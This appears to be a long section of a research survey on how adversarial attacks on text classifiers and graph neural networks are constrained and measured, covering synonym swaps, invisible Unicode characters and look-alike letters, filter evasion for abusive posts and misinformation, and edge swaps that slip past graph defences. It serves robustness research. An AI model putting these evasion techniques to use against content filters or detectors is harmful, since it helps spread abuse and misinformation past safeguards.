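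Character edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Deleting "not" takes four edits because a space is deleted too. In the paraphrase, changing "the" to "that" takes two edits, "film" to "movie" takes five, and "not good" to "poor" takes six. Jaccard similarity is the number of different words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in at least one, so a higher value means more overlap.

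By all three measures, the opposite review is closer to the original than the paraphrase is, so any budget large enough to allow the paraphrase also allows the opposite review.

Edit distance works better for misspellings. Replacing the "o" in "foolish" with a zero is one edit, and readers still recognize the word immediately. The share of words changed is also a partly useful measure. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers judged texts with more altered words to be more suspicious and to keep less of their meaning, but found no correlation between the share of altered words and whether readers still gave the text its original label.

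*Generating Content-Preserving and Semantics-Flipping Adversarial Text* (2022) studies attacks that use small edits to reverse a text's meaning while keeping most of its content and leaving the model's answer unchanged. These edits are the text equivalent of the changes to digits that left robust image models' labels unchanged.

### Why "good" lies close to "bad"

A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, often 300 of them. Word2vec, a widely used method, learns these lists by predicting a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word. Words that appear in similar contexts therefore get similar lists. Both "good" and "bad" can complete "The film was ___", so training tends to give them similar lists even though they are opposites. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) attribute much of the problem with text similarity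 measures to this kind of training.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) met this problem in their attack *TEXTBUGGER* when replacing words with close neighbours. In word2vec, "better" was a neighbour of "worst", so they switched to GloVe embeddings, used only the five nearest neighbours, and said this guaranteed that the replacements were similar in meaning. That guarantee is doubtful, because GloVe is also trained on which words occur near each other.

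Researchers compare embeddings by straight-line distance or by cosine similarity, which depends only on direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors, cos(u, v), is found by multiplying them entry by entry, adding up the results, and dividing by the product of their lengths. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine similarity of 1, although they lie about 2.24 apart. Li and colleagues prefer cosine similarity to distance because a vector's length partly reflects how common the word is, so distance would separate "frog" from its rare scientific name "Anura". If every vector has length 1, the choice makes no difference, because the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cos(u, v). A minimum similarity of 0.9 is then the same rule as a maximum distance of about 0.45.

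Counter-fitted embeddings are ordinary word embeddings adjusted to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks that swap words for synonyms, choose replacements from them. This removes many replacements that would reverse a word's meaning, but the embeddings don't distinguish between different senses of the same word. In one film review, TextFooler changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike", although "motorbike" is a reasonable substitute for "ride" only when "ride" means a vehicle.

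### Comparing whole sentences

A sentence encoder represents a whole sentence as one vector, so the words around a replacement can affect the similarity score. The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) produces a vector of 512 numbers, and an attacker can set a minimum cosine similarity between the vectors of the original and altered text. On a standard collection of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity, USE's scores correlate with the ratings at 0.782. BERT, Google's 2018 language model, reaches 0.865 after training for the task.

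Adversarial pairs are harder to score than the ordinary pairs in such collections, because the two sentences usually share nearly all their words. Herel and colleagues found that USE gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90. TextBugger, the attack by Li's group, accepts any score above 0.8, so this reversal would pass. The check is even weaker on longer documents, where Li's group observed that the score hardly falls because the altered words are a small part of the text. They treat this as a strength of the attack, but it also means that reversing one sentence in a 200-word review could barely lower the score.

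BERTScore compares sentences word by word. BERT gives each word a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence, and each word is then paired with its most similar counterpart in the other text. Write R for the average of these best similarities over the original's words and P for the average over the altered text's words. The score combines them:

BERTScore = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Suppose that after deleting "not", the four shared words each match at 0.95 and the best match for "not" is only 0.6. Then P is 0.95, R is 0.88 and the score is 0.91. Unlike edit distance, the measure tolerates synonyms and changes in word order, but a missing "not" lowers the score only slightly because it is one poor match among several good ones.

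Herel and colleagues tested both measures inside TextFooler. SPE, their own encoder, averages the sentence vectors of seven classifiers trained on labelled text. Five people with advanced or native English rated up to 100 successful attacks per combination from 1 to 4 for similarity of meaning, and an average of 2.5 or more counted as a match. The share of successful attacks that people accepted is the success rate after this check divided by the rate before it.

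| Texts | Accepted with USE | Accepted with BERTScore | Accepted with SPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 27% | 29% | 45% |
| Hate speech tweets | 39% | 57% | 70% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 43% | 42% | 69% |
| Yelp reviews | 8% | 8% | 42% |

When USE or BERTScore was the filter, people rejected most of the supposedly successful attacks on three of the four datasets. The Yelp reviews are the longest texts, which fits the suspicion that these scores fail to reflect local changes.

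SPE does better, partly because several of its classifiers learned to recognise sentiment or emotion, so it separates "good" from "bad" well (0.63). It also gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so tasty" a similarity of 0.95, which Herel's group counts as correct. The two sentences are equally positive, but few people would say they mean the same thing, so SPE seems to test whether a change preserves the label more than whether it preserves the meaning.

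### Fluency and grammar

The measures so far compare two texts. Perplexity and grammar checkers can judge the altered text alone, which makes them candidates for predicting suspicion.

Perplexity, the measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, comes from the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the model gives to the text's n words:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If four words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. A clumsy synonym usually raises perplexity. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" may even lower it, because "the film was good" is an ordinary sentence.

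A text's perplexity depends on the language model's training data. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, tested a crude attack that splits words, inserts stray symbols and adds irrelevant words at the beginning or end. Its texts contained more grammatical errors than those from the other attacks, yet they had lower perplexity, which is meant to indicate greater fluency. They suspect this happened because the language model was trained on a lot of informal writing from social media, which resembles the mangled text.

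LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, applies thousands of hand-written rules along with some statistics. Morris and colleagues used it to compare texts before and after two attacks, and it found more errors in the altered text for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. People rarely make some of these errors. Across 3,115 examples, mistakes like "can't compares" rose from 25 to 328, and "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", rose from 20 to 294.

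Grammar checkers such as LanguageTool miss grammatical nonsense like "sappy motorbike". Their results also differ from readers' judgments of what counts as an error. In Dyrmishi's study, LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the adversarial texts, while people said that 40.6% contained errors that were not in the original. As attacks changed more words, LanguageTool found more errors but people reported fewer.

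Dyrmishi's group also concluded that grammar errors don't make a text look computer-altered, but they may have misread their results. Readers suspected 44.6% of the texts in the "yes" column and 73.0% of those in the "no" column. The group took "yes" to mean that a reader saw errors, but the question was whether the text *respects* grammar rules. If the columns record answers to that question, readers suspected ungrammatical texts much more often, as one would expect.

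### Four constraints instead of one distance

Since no single score covers all this, Morris and colleagues replace the condition D(x, x′) ≤ ε with a set of yes-or-no constraints, and let the purpose of the attack decide which ones apply. They name four kinds:

- **Semantics:** the altered text keeps the original's meaning.
- **Grammaticality:** the changes don't make the grammar worse, as "Shall I compares thee" would.
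- **Overlap:** the two texts share most of their characters or short word sequences, which edit distance can check.
- **Non-suspicion:** a reader who sees only the altered text doesn't think anyone has modified it.

Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar but wants little overlap with the source. An attacker who relies on misspellings gives up good grammar but keeps the edit distance from the original low. A pirated document, like the pirated boxing match, doesn't need to look unsuspicious.

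The text attacks TextFooler and GeneticAttack were both meant to preserve meaning and grammar and to look natural. To test whether they preserved meaning, Morris and colleagues showed people the original and altered texts side by side with the differences highlighted. People rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten people rated each pair, and there were 100 pairs for each combination of attack and dataset. Morris and colleagues proposed that an attack should average at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

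In a test of whether altered text looks suspicious, people read a mix of unaltered film reviews and ones altered by TextFooler, and judged which were altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They flagged 57% of the altered reviews and 18.6% of the unaltered ones.

The group then looked for thresholds that match human judgment by having people rate word swaps, and then whole passages made under different limits. Based on these ratings, it set the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement at 0.9, up from 0.5 in TextFooler, and the minimum between passages at 0.98, measured with a BERT encoder. The adjusted attack also rejects any swap that adds an error LanguageTool can find. SNLI and MNLI, the last two datasets in the table, test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

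| Texts | Meaning, original limits | Meaning, tight limits | Success, original limits | Success, tight limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The attack's success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, mostly because of the limit on swapped words. Without that limit, the adjusted attack succeeds 53% to 87% of the time, while removing the grammar check barely changes its success rate.

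Loose limits also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than that of GeneticAttack, which had a stricter limit, requiring a word similarity of 0.75. When Morris and colleagues tested both search methods under the same limits, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often but needed far more queries to the model. Its success rate was 95.0% against TextFooler's 91.1% under the loose limits, and 12.0% against 10.6% under the tight ones.

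Morris and colleagues infer that models are fairly robust to synonym swaps that actually preserve meaning and grammar. But some of the fall in attack success must come from the filter, because a strict threshold on a poor measure rejects good paraphrases along with bad ones. When Herel's group used SPE in the adjusted attack, it succeeded on 8% to 13% of texts, compared with under 3% with USE, and people accepted most of the extra examples.

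### Two studies of readers, two questions

TextBugger's user study had much more favourable results for adversarial text than Dyrmishi's. Li and colleagues gave 500 original and 500 altered texts to 297 online workers, who labelled each as positive or negative, or as toxic or not, and marked any suspicious words or inappropriate expressions. Workers correctly labelled 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. They found only 30.1% of the errors added by the attack, compared with 38.0% of those already in the texts. Li and colleagues conclude that the perturbations are inconspicuous.

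Dyrmishi's study used over 3,000 reviews of at most 50 words. Participants labelled single texts, said whether a computer had altered them, and rated each text's grammar and clarity. Next they saw four more altered texts, learned how many words had changed in each, and had to pick out those words. Finally, they compared the same four texts with their originals.

| | Altered texts | Original texts |
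|---|---|---|
| Labelled correctly | 71.86% | 88.78% |
| Suspected of alteration | 60.33% | 21.43% |
| Clarity, from 1 to 4 | 2.60 | 3.44 |
| Meaning preserved, from 1 to 4 | 2.11 | – |

Participants picked out 52.38% of the altered words when they knew how many to look for. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated least clear, compared with 25.5% of those they rated clearest.

Much of the contrast comes from the different questions asked. Li's study did not ask workers whether a computer had altered the text or whether the meaning had changed. A text can keep its label but still arouse suspicion, as many of TextFooler's did, or lose much of its meaning. In Dyrmishi's study, people correctly labelled 86.8% of the texts from the Kuleshov attack but rated their preservation of meaning at only 2.09.

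People probably labelled so many more of TextBugger's texts correctly because of the kind of change it makes. The question can't be the reason, because both studies asked for a label. TextBugger mostly misspells words or splits them with a space, which readers can undo, while the attacks in the later study replace words with different ones. TextBugger's film reviews also come from a collection in which the average review is 216 words long, which leaves plenty of intact text to judge from.

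In *PromptRobust* (2023), five volunteers compared 100 altered instructions for language models with the originals and judged whether each pair meant the same. For every kind of attack tested, they judged that at least 85% of the altered instructions kept their meaning. This tests meaning more directly than a label does, but it doesn't test whether the instructions look natural.

### Text that looks identical

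The closest equivalent in text to an invisible change in an image is a change to the stored characters that doesn't alter how the text looks on screen. Unicode, the standard for storing text, gives every character a number. The Latin letter "a" and a Cyrillic letter that looks just like it have different numbers, and some valid characters don't show up on the screen. A language model receives these numbers, so swapping or adding such characters changes its input even though a person sees the same text.

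*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) calls a change to text imperceptible if standard software displays both versions identically, or if the difference is too slight for an average reader to notice in common fonts. It describes four types of change: invisible characters, look-alike letters, control codes that change the display order, and control codes that delete characters from view. One such change could significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance, and three could break most of the models tested. When one letter in "paypal" was replaced with a look-alike, Google Translate rendered the word as the Russian for "father".

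Boucher and colleagues suggest that, instead of asking people, researchers could compare how two texts look by rendering both as images and limiting the largest difference between corresponding pixels. The difference is zero for texts that display identically, so the usual doubts about pixel norms don't apply. Edit distance is useless for this comparison because adding 250 invisible characters puts a text at least 250 edits from the original without changing how it looks.

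*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested these changes outside the laboratory by sending altered messages between phones. Invisible characters and look-alikes arrived intact over both SMS and its successor RCS, and looked identical on Android and iOS. Software can counter these changes by stripping invisible characters, mapping look-alikes to a standard letter, or reading the text from a rendered image as a person would. Boucher and colleagues warn that some applications can't use all of these defences because of their requirements or limited resources.

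### Does an attack on text have to be hidden?

As with images, people who attack text models often do not need to go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues give the example of people who post abuse online. They only need to get past the filter and be understood, and they simply misspell words or add harmless ones. The paper therefore treats fooling the detector, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries as more important goals for an attacker than making small edits or writing fluently.

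To support this, the group compared their crude attack with published ones on security tasks, where the attacker sees only whether the filter accepts a text. On a set of abusive tweets, the crude attack fooled a BERT classifier 72.4% of the time, compared with 10.4% for TextFooler. Human judges scored how well the attacks on toxic text kept the harmful meaning, with 2 as the maximum. The crude attack scored 1.98, although it visibly damaged the text. The attacks built to look natural often lost the meaning. TextFooler scored 0.87, and BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to choose replacement words, scored 0.35.

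*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), an older survey, requires changes that readers don't notice and that preserve grammar and meaning. It argues that attacks using invalid words would struggle against a real system, because people and grammar software easily catch such words. TextBugger's results lend this some support. Its success rate against Microsoft's sentiment service fell from 100% to 32.2% after a spelling checker was run on the film reviews. But the attack still worked on about a third of the reviews, and Chen's group found that character attacks continued to outperform word swaps when the model had a defence.

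Chen and colleagues' argument is convincing for abuse but much weaker for deception. A phishing email or fake news story has to persuade its reader, and Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that awkward wording can give it away. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, and would sacrifice fluency only when it conflicts with the main goals. No measure of text can settle the remaining dispute, which is over how often an attacker has to get past a suspicious reader.

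### Language models as judges of meaning

Because asking people about every altered text is slow and expensive, *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes automatic measures as stand-ins for human checks. Language models are a newer stand-in, since researchers can ask them the same questions they would ask people. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) used GPT-4 alongside human raters, and by 2026 the practice was common enough that several papers had measured how well it works.

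Most of them report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters because most pairs in these studies preserve meaning. If two raters each label a random 95% of pairs "same", they agree on 90.5% of pairs on average. An observed agreement of 94% then gives a κ of only 0.37.

| Study | Judge | κ, judge and people | κ, people with each other |
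|---|---|---|---|
| *Brittlebench* (2026) | GPT-4o | 0.678 | 0.714 |
| *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.680 and 0.639 | 0.634 |

*Brittlebench* had three people and GPT-4o rate paraphrased prompts on a five-point scale, and measured their agreement with a κ that gives partial credit when ratings are close but not identical. The other study compared its judge model with two annotators on 150 examples. In both studies, the model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, which is better than GPT-4o did with altered images.

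Neither result shows that the judge reliably catches failures. In the Brittlebench data, GPT-4o found only five failures among 2,400 paraphrases. With so few bad examples, a judge that approved everything would look almost as accurate, and κ becomes unstable. In the hallucination study, the judge was also one of the models under attack. The researchers checked whether it favoured its own answers when judging hallucinations, but not when judging meaning.

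People disagree about whether two texts mean the same thing, which limits how well any judge of similarity can do. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) rewrites false claims to get them past misinformation detectors. Its annotators agreed perfectly on whether a rewritten claim was coherent, but less on whether it was equivalent to the original (κ = 0.610). Much of this disagreement came from slight shifts of emphasis. The paper concludes that no single measure is enough, and combines embedding scores with a language model that checks whether the central claim is preserved.

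The judgment can be easier when it is narrowed to whether one text entails another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. *D-Judge* (2026) uses a model trained to recognise entailment and accepts two texts only if each entails the other. This suits the film review, since "not good" doesn't entail "good", while "poor" and "not good" come close to entailing each other. In a check on 100 rewritten answers, people agreed with the test on 90.0% of the pairs it accepted, and the test matched human judgments better than embedding similarity did. However, the people were asked whether both answers gave the same amount of usable information, which is a looser standard than having the same meaning.

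A judge can also approve a text simply because it has hardly changed. *perturber* (2026), a service that rewrites text while keeping its meaning, therefore reports edit distance alongside the verdicts of its judge, Llama 3.3 70B. A large edit distance is better here, because a verdict of "same meaning" is informative only when the wording has changed.

An attack that uses a judge as its filter keeps whatever the judge accepts, including its mistakes, so it tests the judge harder than a random sample of paraphrases does. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposed attacking the similarity check itself by searching for texts that pass although their meaning has changed. The agreement figures for language-model judges don't come from such a search, so they may be too high for a judge that an attacker can query repeatedly.

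## Measuring similarity in graphs

A graph consists of nodes and edges, each of which joins a pair of nodes. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, and an edge means that one paper cites the other. Cora-ML, a network of machine-learning papers that researchers often use to test attacks, has 2,810 nodes, 7,981 edges and seven topics. Each paper has features, a list of 2,879 numbers that record which words appear in its abstract.

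The usual task, node classification, is to predict the topics of most papers from the known topics of a few. A graph neural network combines each paper's features with those of its neighbours, and usually of its neighbours' neighbours. This helps because papers mostly cite others on the same topic, a tendency known as homophily.

An attacker can change a paper's predicted topic by changing its links, or even by acting only through other papers. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) introduced the Nettack attack, which alters a few edges and words around a chosen paper. They retrained the network on the altered graph because the same graph usually serves for both training and prediction. On Cora-ML, the network correctly labelled 90% of the chosen papers before the attack and 1% afterwards. When the attacker could act only through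 five of each paper's neighbours, the network still labelled 67% correctly.

### Nobody sees the extra edge

"Perceptible" has no clear meaning for such a change, because whether it is noticed depends on who looks and at which part. As Zügner and colleagues note, an edge can't change by a tiny amount, and nobody can check a large graph by eye. But a program that compares the original and altered graphs finds the extra edge at once, and someone who knows a particular paper might spot a false entry in its reference list.

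Researchers have therefore mostly replaced the human observer with counts and statistics. The simplest is the edge budget. A computer can store a graph as an adjacency matrix A, a table with one row and one column per node, which has a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. If edges have no direction, each one appears twice, because an edge between papers 3 and 7 puts a 1 in row 3, column 7 and another in row 7, column 3. With the L0 norm, which counts changed entries, the limit that Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, use is

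‖A′ − A‖₀ ≤ 2Δ

where A′ is the altered matrix. The budget Δ is thus the number of edges added or removed, or half the number of changed entries.

A budget can limit an attack on a single node or on the whole graph. For a single node, Zügner and colleagues allowed two more changes than the node's degree (its number of edges), because well-connected nodes are harder to attack. Their budget also covers changed words, and each changed word counts as much as a changed edge. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) suspect that the two should not count equally, since changing an edge probably affects the model more. Their attack lowers accuracy across the whole graph and typically changes 5% of the edges.

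### Two edges can be a whole neighbourhood

In Cora-ML, an attacker who may change two edges can replace all of a paper's neighbours. This alters only four of the adjacency matrix's 7.9 million entries, a far smaller share of the data than any pixel budget allows. For example, if a paper on neural networks has only one link, to another paper on neural networks, the attacker can delete that link and add one to a paper on genetic algorithms. With the same budget, the attacker could cut a paper with two links off from the graph entirely, which is why Zügner and Günnemann forbid changes that leave a node without edges.

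Most papers in Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers, have between two and five links, and the average is 3.9. Limiting the total number of changes to the graph doesn't protect these papers. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that a budget of 5% of Cora's 5,278 edges allows 263 changes, which the attacker can distribute freely.

### Keeping the degrees alike

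Zügner and colleagues worried that a budget alone might let through graphs that look unrealistic, so they added an unnoticeability constraint. In many real networks, a few nodes have very many edges and most have few, roughly following a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree x is proportional to x^(−α). Two graphs with very different degree distributions are easy to tell apart. The constraint therefore tests whether one power law could describe both graphs:

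1. List the degrees of all nodes that have at least a minimum number of edges, d_min, once for the original graph and once for the altered one.
2. Fit a power law to each list of n degrees. The exponent is approximately α = 1 + n / Σ log(dᵢ / (d_min − ½)).
3. Pool the two lists and fit a third power law to all the degrees together.
4. Calculate the log-likelihood l of each list under its own fit, which is higher when the fit describes the degrees better, and compare the two separate fits with the shared one: Λ = 2 × (l_before + l_after − l_pooled).
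5. Accept the change only if Λ is below about 0.004.

Suppose only five papers in a small network have two or more links, with degrees 2, 2, 2, 3 and 5. With d_min = 2, α is 2.81. The attacker links two of the degree-2 papers, so the degrees become 2, 3, 3, 3 and 5, and α falls to 2.40. With the usual likelihood for a power law, Λ is about 0.17, and the test rejects the change. In a graph with thousands of nodes, a single edge changes α far less.

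The threshold looks extremely strict, since an ordinary test at the 5% level would call the two lists different only if Λ exceeded 3.84. Zügner and colleagues reasoned that an inspector looking for tampering would rather raise many false alarms than miss a real case. They therefore set the limit low enough that two lists drawn independently from the same power law would fail 95% of the time.

But an altered graph is the original with a few edges changed, not an independent draw, so nearly all its degrees are identical and Λ starts at zero. The limit is therefore much easier to meet than you would expect from the 95%. The test also assumes a power law, which some real graphs don't follow, as Gosch and colleagues note.

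### Which words may appear together

The second rule of Zügner and colleagues concerns features. An attacker may always delete a word from a paper, but may add one only if it fits the words already there. To check this, the rule uses a second graph in which the nodes are words and an edge means that two words have appeared in the same paper. Imagine starting at a random word of the paper and following a random edge. The probability of arriving at a new word i is

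p(i) = (1/|S|) × Σ over words j in S of Eᵢⱼ / dⱼ

where S is the set of the paper's words, |S| is how many there are, Eᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j have appeared together and 0 if not, and dⱼ is the number of words that have appeared with j. The rule accepts i if p(i) is more than half the highest value possible for that paper.

For example, suppose a paper contains two words, "bayesian" and "method", which have appeared with 10 and 1,000 other words respectively. If "inference" has appeared with both, its score is (1/10 + 1/1,000) / 2 = 0.0505, the maximum. If "robots" has appeared only with "method", its score is 0.0005, far below the limit of about 0.025. Appearing with a common word like "method" adds little to the score because common words appear with almost any other word.

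The rule changed which words the attack chose on Cora-ML. Without it, the words that the attack altered most in papers on neural networks included "david", which had never occurred in those papers. With it, they included "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference". These are less suspicious, but probabilistic methods are another topic in the dataset. If an attacker adds several such words to an abstract, a reader might reasonably decide that the paper's topic has changed, and the rule does not check whether the original label still applies.

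### Swapping two edges

The degree test has a similar gap, which a four-node example can show. Gosch and colleagues take two edges, i–j and u–v, and swap their endpoints to get i–v and u–j. Here is the swap for four papers, each with one link.

| Paper | Topic | Linked to, before | Linked to, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | Neural networks | j | v |
| j | Neural networks | i | u |
| u | Genetic algorithms | v | j |
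| v | Genetic algorithms | u | i |

Every paper still has one link, so the list of degrees is unchanged and Λ is zero. But each paper now links to the other topic instead of its own. Repeating the swap across a network can turn a graph in which papers cite their own topic into one in which they mostly cite others. If the pairs of edges are chosen at random, repeated swaps eventually destroy the original structure without changing the degree distribution.

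Each swap takes four edge changes, so a budget still limits how many swaps an attacker can make. A budget of 263 on Cora allows 65 swaps, which can replace one link for each of up to 260 papers, or almost a tenth of the network. A swap replaces the whole neighbourhood of any paper that has only one link.

The test can also reject changes that preserve the labels. For example, adding many links between papers on the same topic changes the degree distribution but only makes the topics clearer. An unchanged degree distribution is neither sufficient nor necessary for an unchanged label.

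### Should the constraint stay?

In practice, the constraint hardly hinders attackers. Zügner and colleagues found that Nettack still succeeded under it. Zügner and Günnemann ran their attack on Citeseer, another citation network, with and without the constraint, and the attacked model's accuracy fell about as much either way. They conclude that researchers should always enforce the constraint, since it makes attacks harder to notice and barely weakens them.

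Mujkanovic and colleagues start from the same result but drop the constraint on degree distribution. They object that the degree distribution is an arbitrary choice among the many properties by which two graphs might differ. They also note that it describes the whole graph, while node classification depends on local labels, and that the connection between the two is unclear. Since attacks get around the constraint so easily, they regard it as a weak extra defence that does not belong in the definition of an attack.

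The two positions partly concern different uses of the constraint. Preserving the degree distribution makes a test more realistic if someone monitors that distribution, because an attacker then has reason to preserve it. But the swap shows that the constraint can't guarantee that a node keeps its correct label. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe unnoticeability as usually a stand-in for an unchanged label, and for that purpose their case is stronger.

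Automated defences can inspect graphs in place of a human. Jaccard-GCN, one of the defences Mujkanovic and colleagues tested, deletes edges between nodes whose features have little in common, because earlier attacks tended to add such edges. An attacker who knows about the filter can choose edges that pass it. The group designed attacks of this kind for seven popular defences, and most of the defences were little or no better than an undefended network. An edge that passes one filter may still be harmful, and a filter based on past attacks gives little evidence about new ones.

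### Other statistics, and what they miss

Researchers have proposed preserving other properties, such as degree assortativity, which measures whether well-connected nodes tend to link to other well-connected nodes. In 2021 Jintang Li's group used the change in assortativity to measure how noticeable an attack is. According to Gosch and colleagues, all the attacks in that work changed assortativity by a few percent at most, and by less than 1% on most datasets, though they were very effective. A swap between two edges whose endpoints have matching degrees doesn't change assortativity.

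Spectral distances compare the eigenvalues of two graphs' adjacency matrices. These eigenvalues reflect a graph's overall structure, such as how strongly it divides into clusters. Spectral distances also fail to detect the swap. If the four papers form a graph of their own, the eigenvalues are 1, 1, −1 and −1 before and after the swap, because each version consists of two separate pairs. Any statistic that doesn't depend on which node is which has the same value for both versions.

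Spectral defences have also failed. SVD-GCN keeps only the main components of the adjacency matrix, because the edges that Nettack adds mostly affect the minor ones. Mujkanovic and colleagues designed an attack to favour edges in line with the main components, which reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to 24% in one test and 9% in another.

A better candidate uses the features. In 2022 Yongqiang Chen's group studied injection attacks, in which the attacker leaves existing edges alone and adds new nodes, such as fake accounts. Their measure, which Gosch and colleagues describe, is the homophily of a single node u:

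h(u) = cosine similarity between Xᵤ and Σ over neighbours j of Xⱼ / √(dⱼ × dᵤ)

Xᵤ and Xⱼ are the features of the node and its neighbour, and dᵤ and dⱼ are their degrees. If a node has the features (1, 0) and its only neighbour has the same features, h is 1. If an attacker then adds a fake neighbour with the features (0, 1) and the same degree as the first, the sum points towards (1, 1) and h drops to 0.71. Across a whole graph, injected nodes produce a group of unusually low h values that the original graph didn't have. Limiting the change in h prevents this.

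The limit is much less effective against an attacker who only changes edges, because such attacks barely alter the distribution of h. In the example, the attacker could link the node to a real paper on another topic that uses similar words, with the features (0.9, 0.3), and h would still be 0.99. With enough nodes to choose from, an attacker can usually find some like this.

### Graphs with known answers

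To find out when a change goes too far, Gosch and colleagues built graphs for which they could calculate the correct answer. They used a contextual stochastic block model, which generates random graphs. The model assigns each node to one of two classes with equal probability, then draws the node's 21 features from a bell curve centred on a different point for each class. It links two nodes with a probability of 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, these probabilities give each node about as many links within and outside its class as a paper in Cora has.

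Because the process that generates the graph is known, the probability of each class can be calculated for any node, given its features, its links and the classes of the other nodes. The Bayes classifier picks the more likely class, and no other classifier can do better on average. Gosch and colleagues treat its prediction as the true class and count a change to the graph as too large once it makes the other class more likely.

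A link to a node of one class multiplies the odds for that class by about 4.2. A node with a single neighbour and uninformative features therefore has an 81% chance of belonging to the neighbour's class. Replacing that neighbour with one from the other class takes two edge changes and gives the other class the 81% chance instead. Gosch and colleagues prove that adding a link to the other class and deleting a link to the node's own class shift the odds by the same factor, and that no single edge change shifts them more.

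A node's features can outweigh a few links if they are informative enough, which depends on K, the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. At K = 1.5, an average node's features carry slightly less evidence than one link, and at K = 3 they carry about as much as three links. The table shows how often the more likely class flipped when the researchers linked a node to others from the opposite class.

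| | K = 0.5 | K = 1.5 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy from features alone | 59.0% | 76.5% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Class flips after 1 added link | 11.2% | 6.8% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| After 2 | 31.2% | 19.8% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| After 4 | 73.0% | 58.1% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| After as many as the node's degree | 60.0% | 49.1% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| After two more than its degree | 100% | 92.9% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

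The last row corresponds to the budget in the original Nettack experiments. When links help determine a node's class, that budget allows changes that flip the true class of most nodes. At K = 1.5, adding just two links is enough to flip it for a fifth of the nodes. The budget also allows real adversarial examples, in which the model's prediction changes but the Bayes classifier's doesn't, so a single limit on the number of changes can't separate these from changes that flip the true class.

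### Robust for too long

If edge changes have flipped a node's more likely class, a good model should change its answer. Gosch and colleagues call a model over-robust at a node if it classified the node correctly in the original graph but keeps the same answer after the flip, the equivalent of excessive invariance in image models. They measure over-robustness as the share of withstood edge changes that come after the flip. A model that withstands five changes at a node whose class flips after three has an over-robustness of 40%.

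They used a deliberately weak attack that links the target to the nodes of the other class with the most similar features. Each such link shifts the true odds as much as any other, but a graph neural network's prediction barely changes because the new neighbour's features resemble the target's. The table gives the share of measured robustness that lies beyond the point where the true class flips, at K = 0.5 and with a budget equal to the node's degree. GCN is a standard graph neural network. Label propagation ignores features and spreads the known labels along the edges. GR-BCD is an attack that uses the model's own gradients.

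| Model | Weak attack | Nettack | GR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that ignores edges | 35.6% | 26.4% | – |
| GCN | 30.3% | 11.4% | 7.6% |
| GCN with label propagation | 20.9% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Label propagation alone | 13.7% | 5.4% | – |

Changing edges cannot alter the predictions of a network that ignores them, so the first row shows the over-robustness of a perfectly resistant model. GCN's over-robustness is close to that level under the weak attack. The stronger attacks give lower figures because they usually fool GCN before the true class changes. The same model can therefore be too sensitive to some edges and not sensitive enough to others.

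Part of the gap arises because the Bayes classifier uses the class labels of the target's neighbours, while GCN uses only their features at prediction time. Adding label propagation supplies the missing labels, and it reduced over-robustness on these graphs without lowering accuracy.

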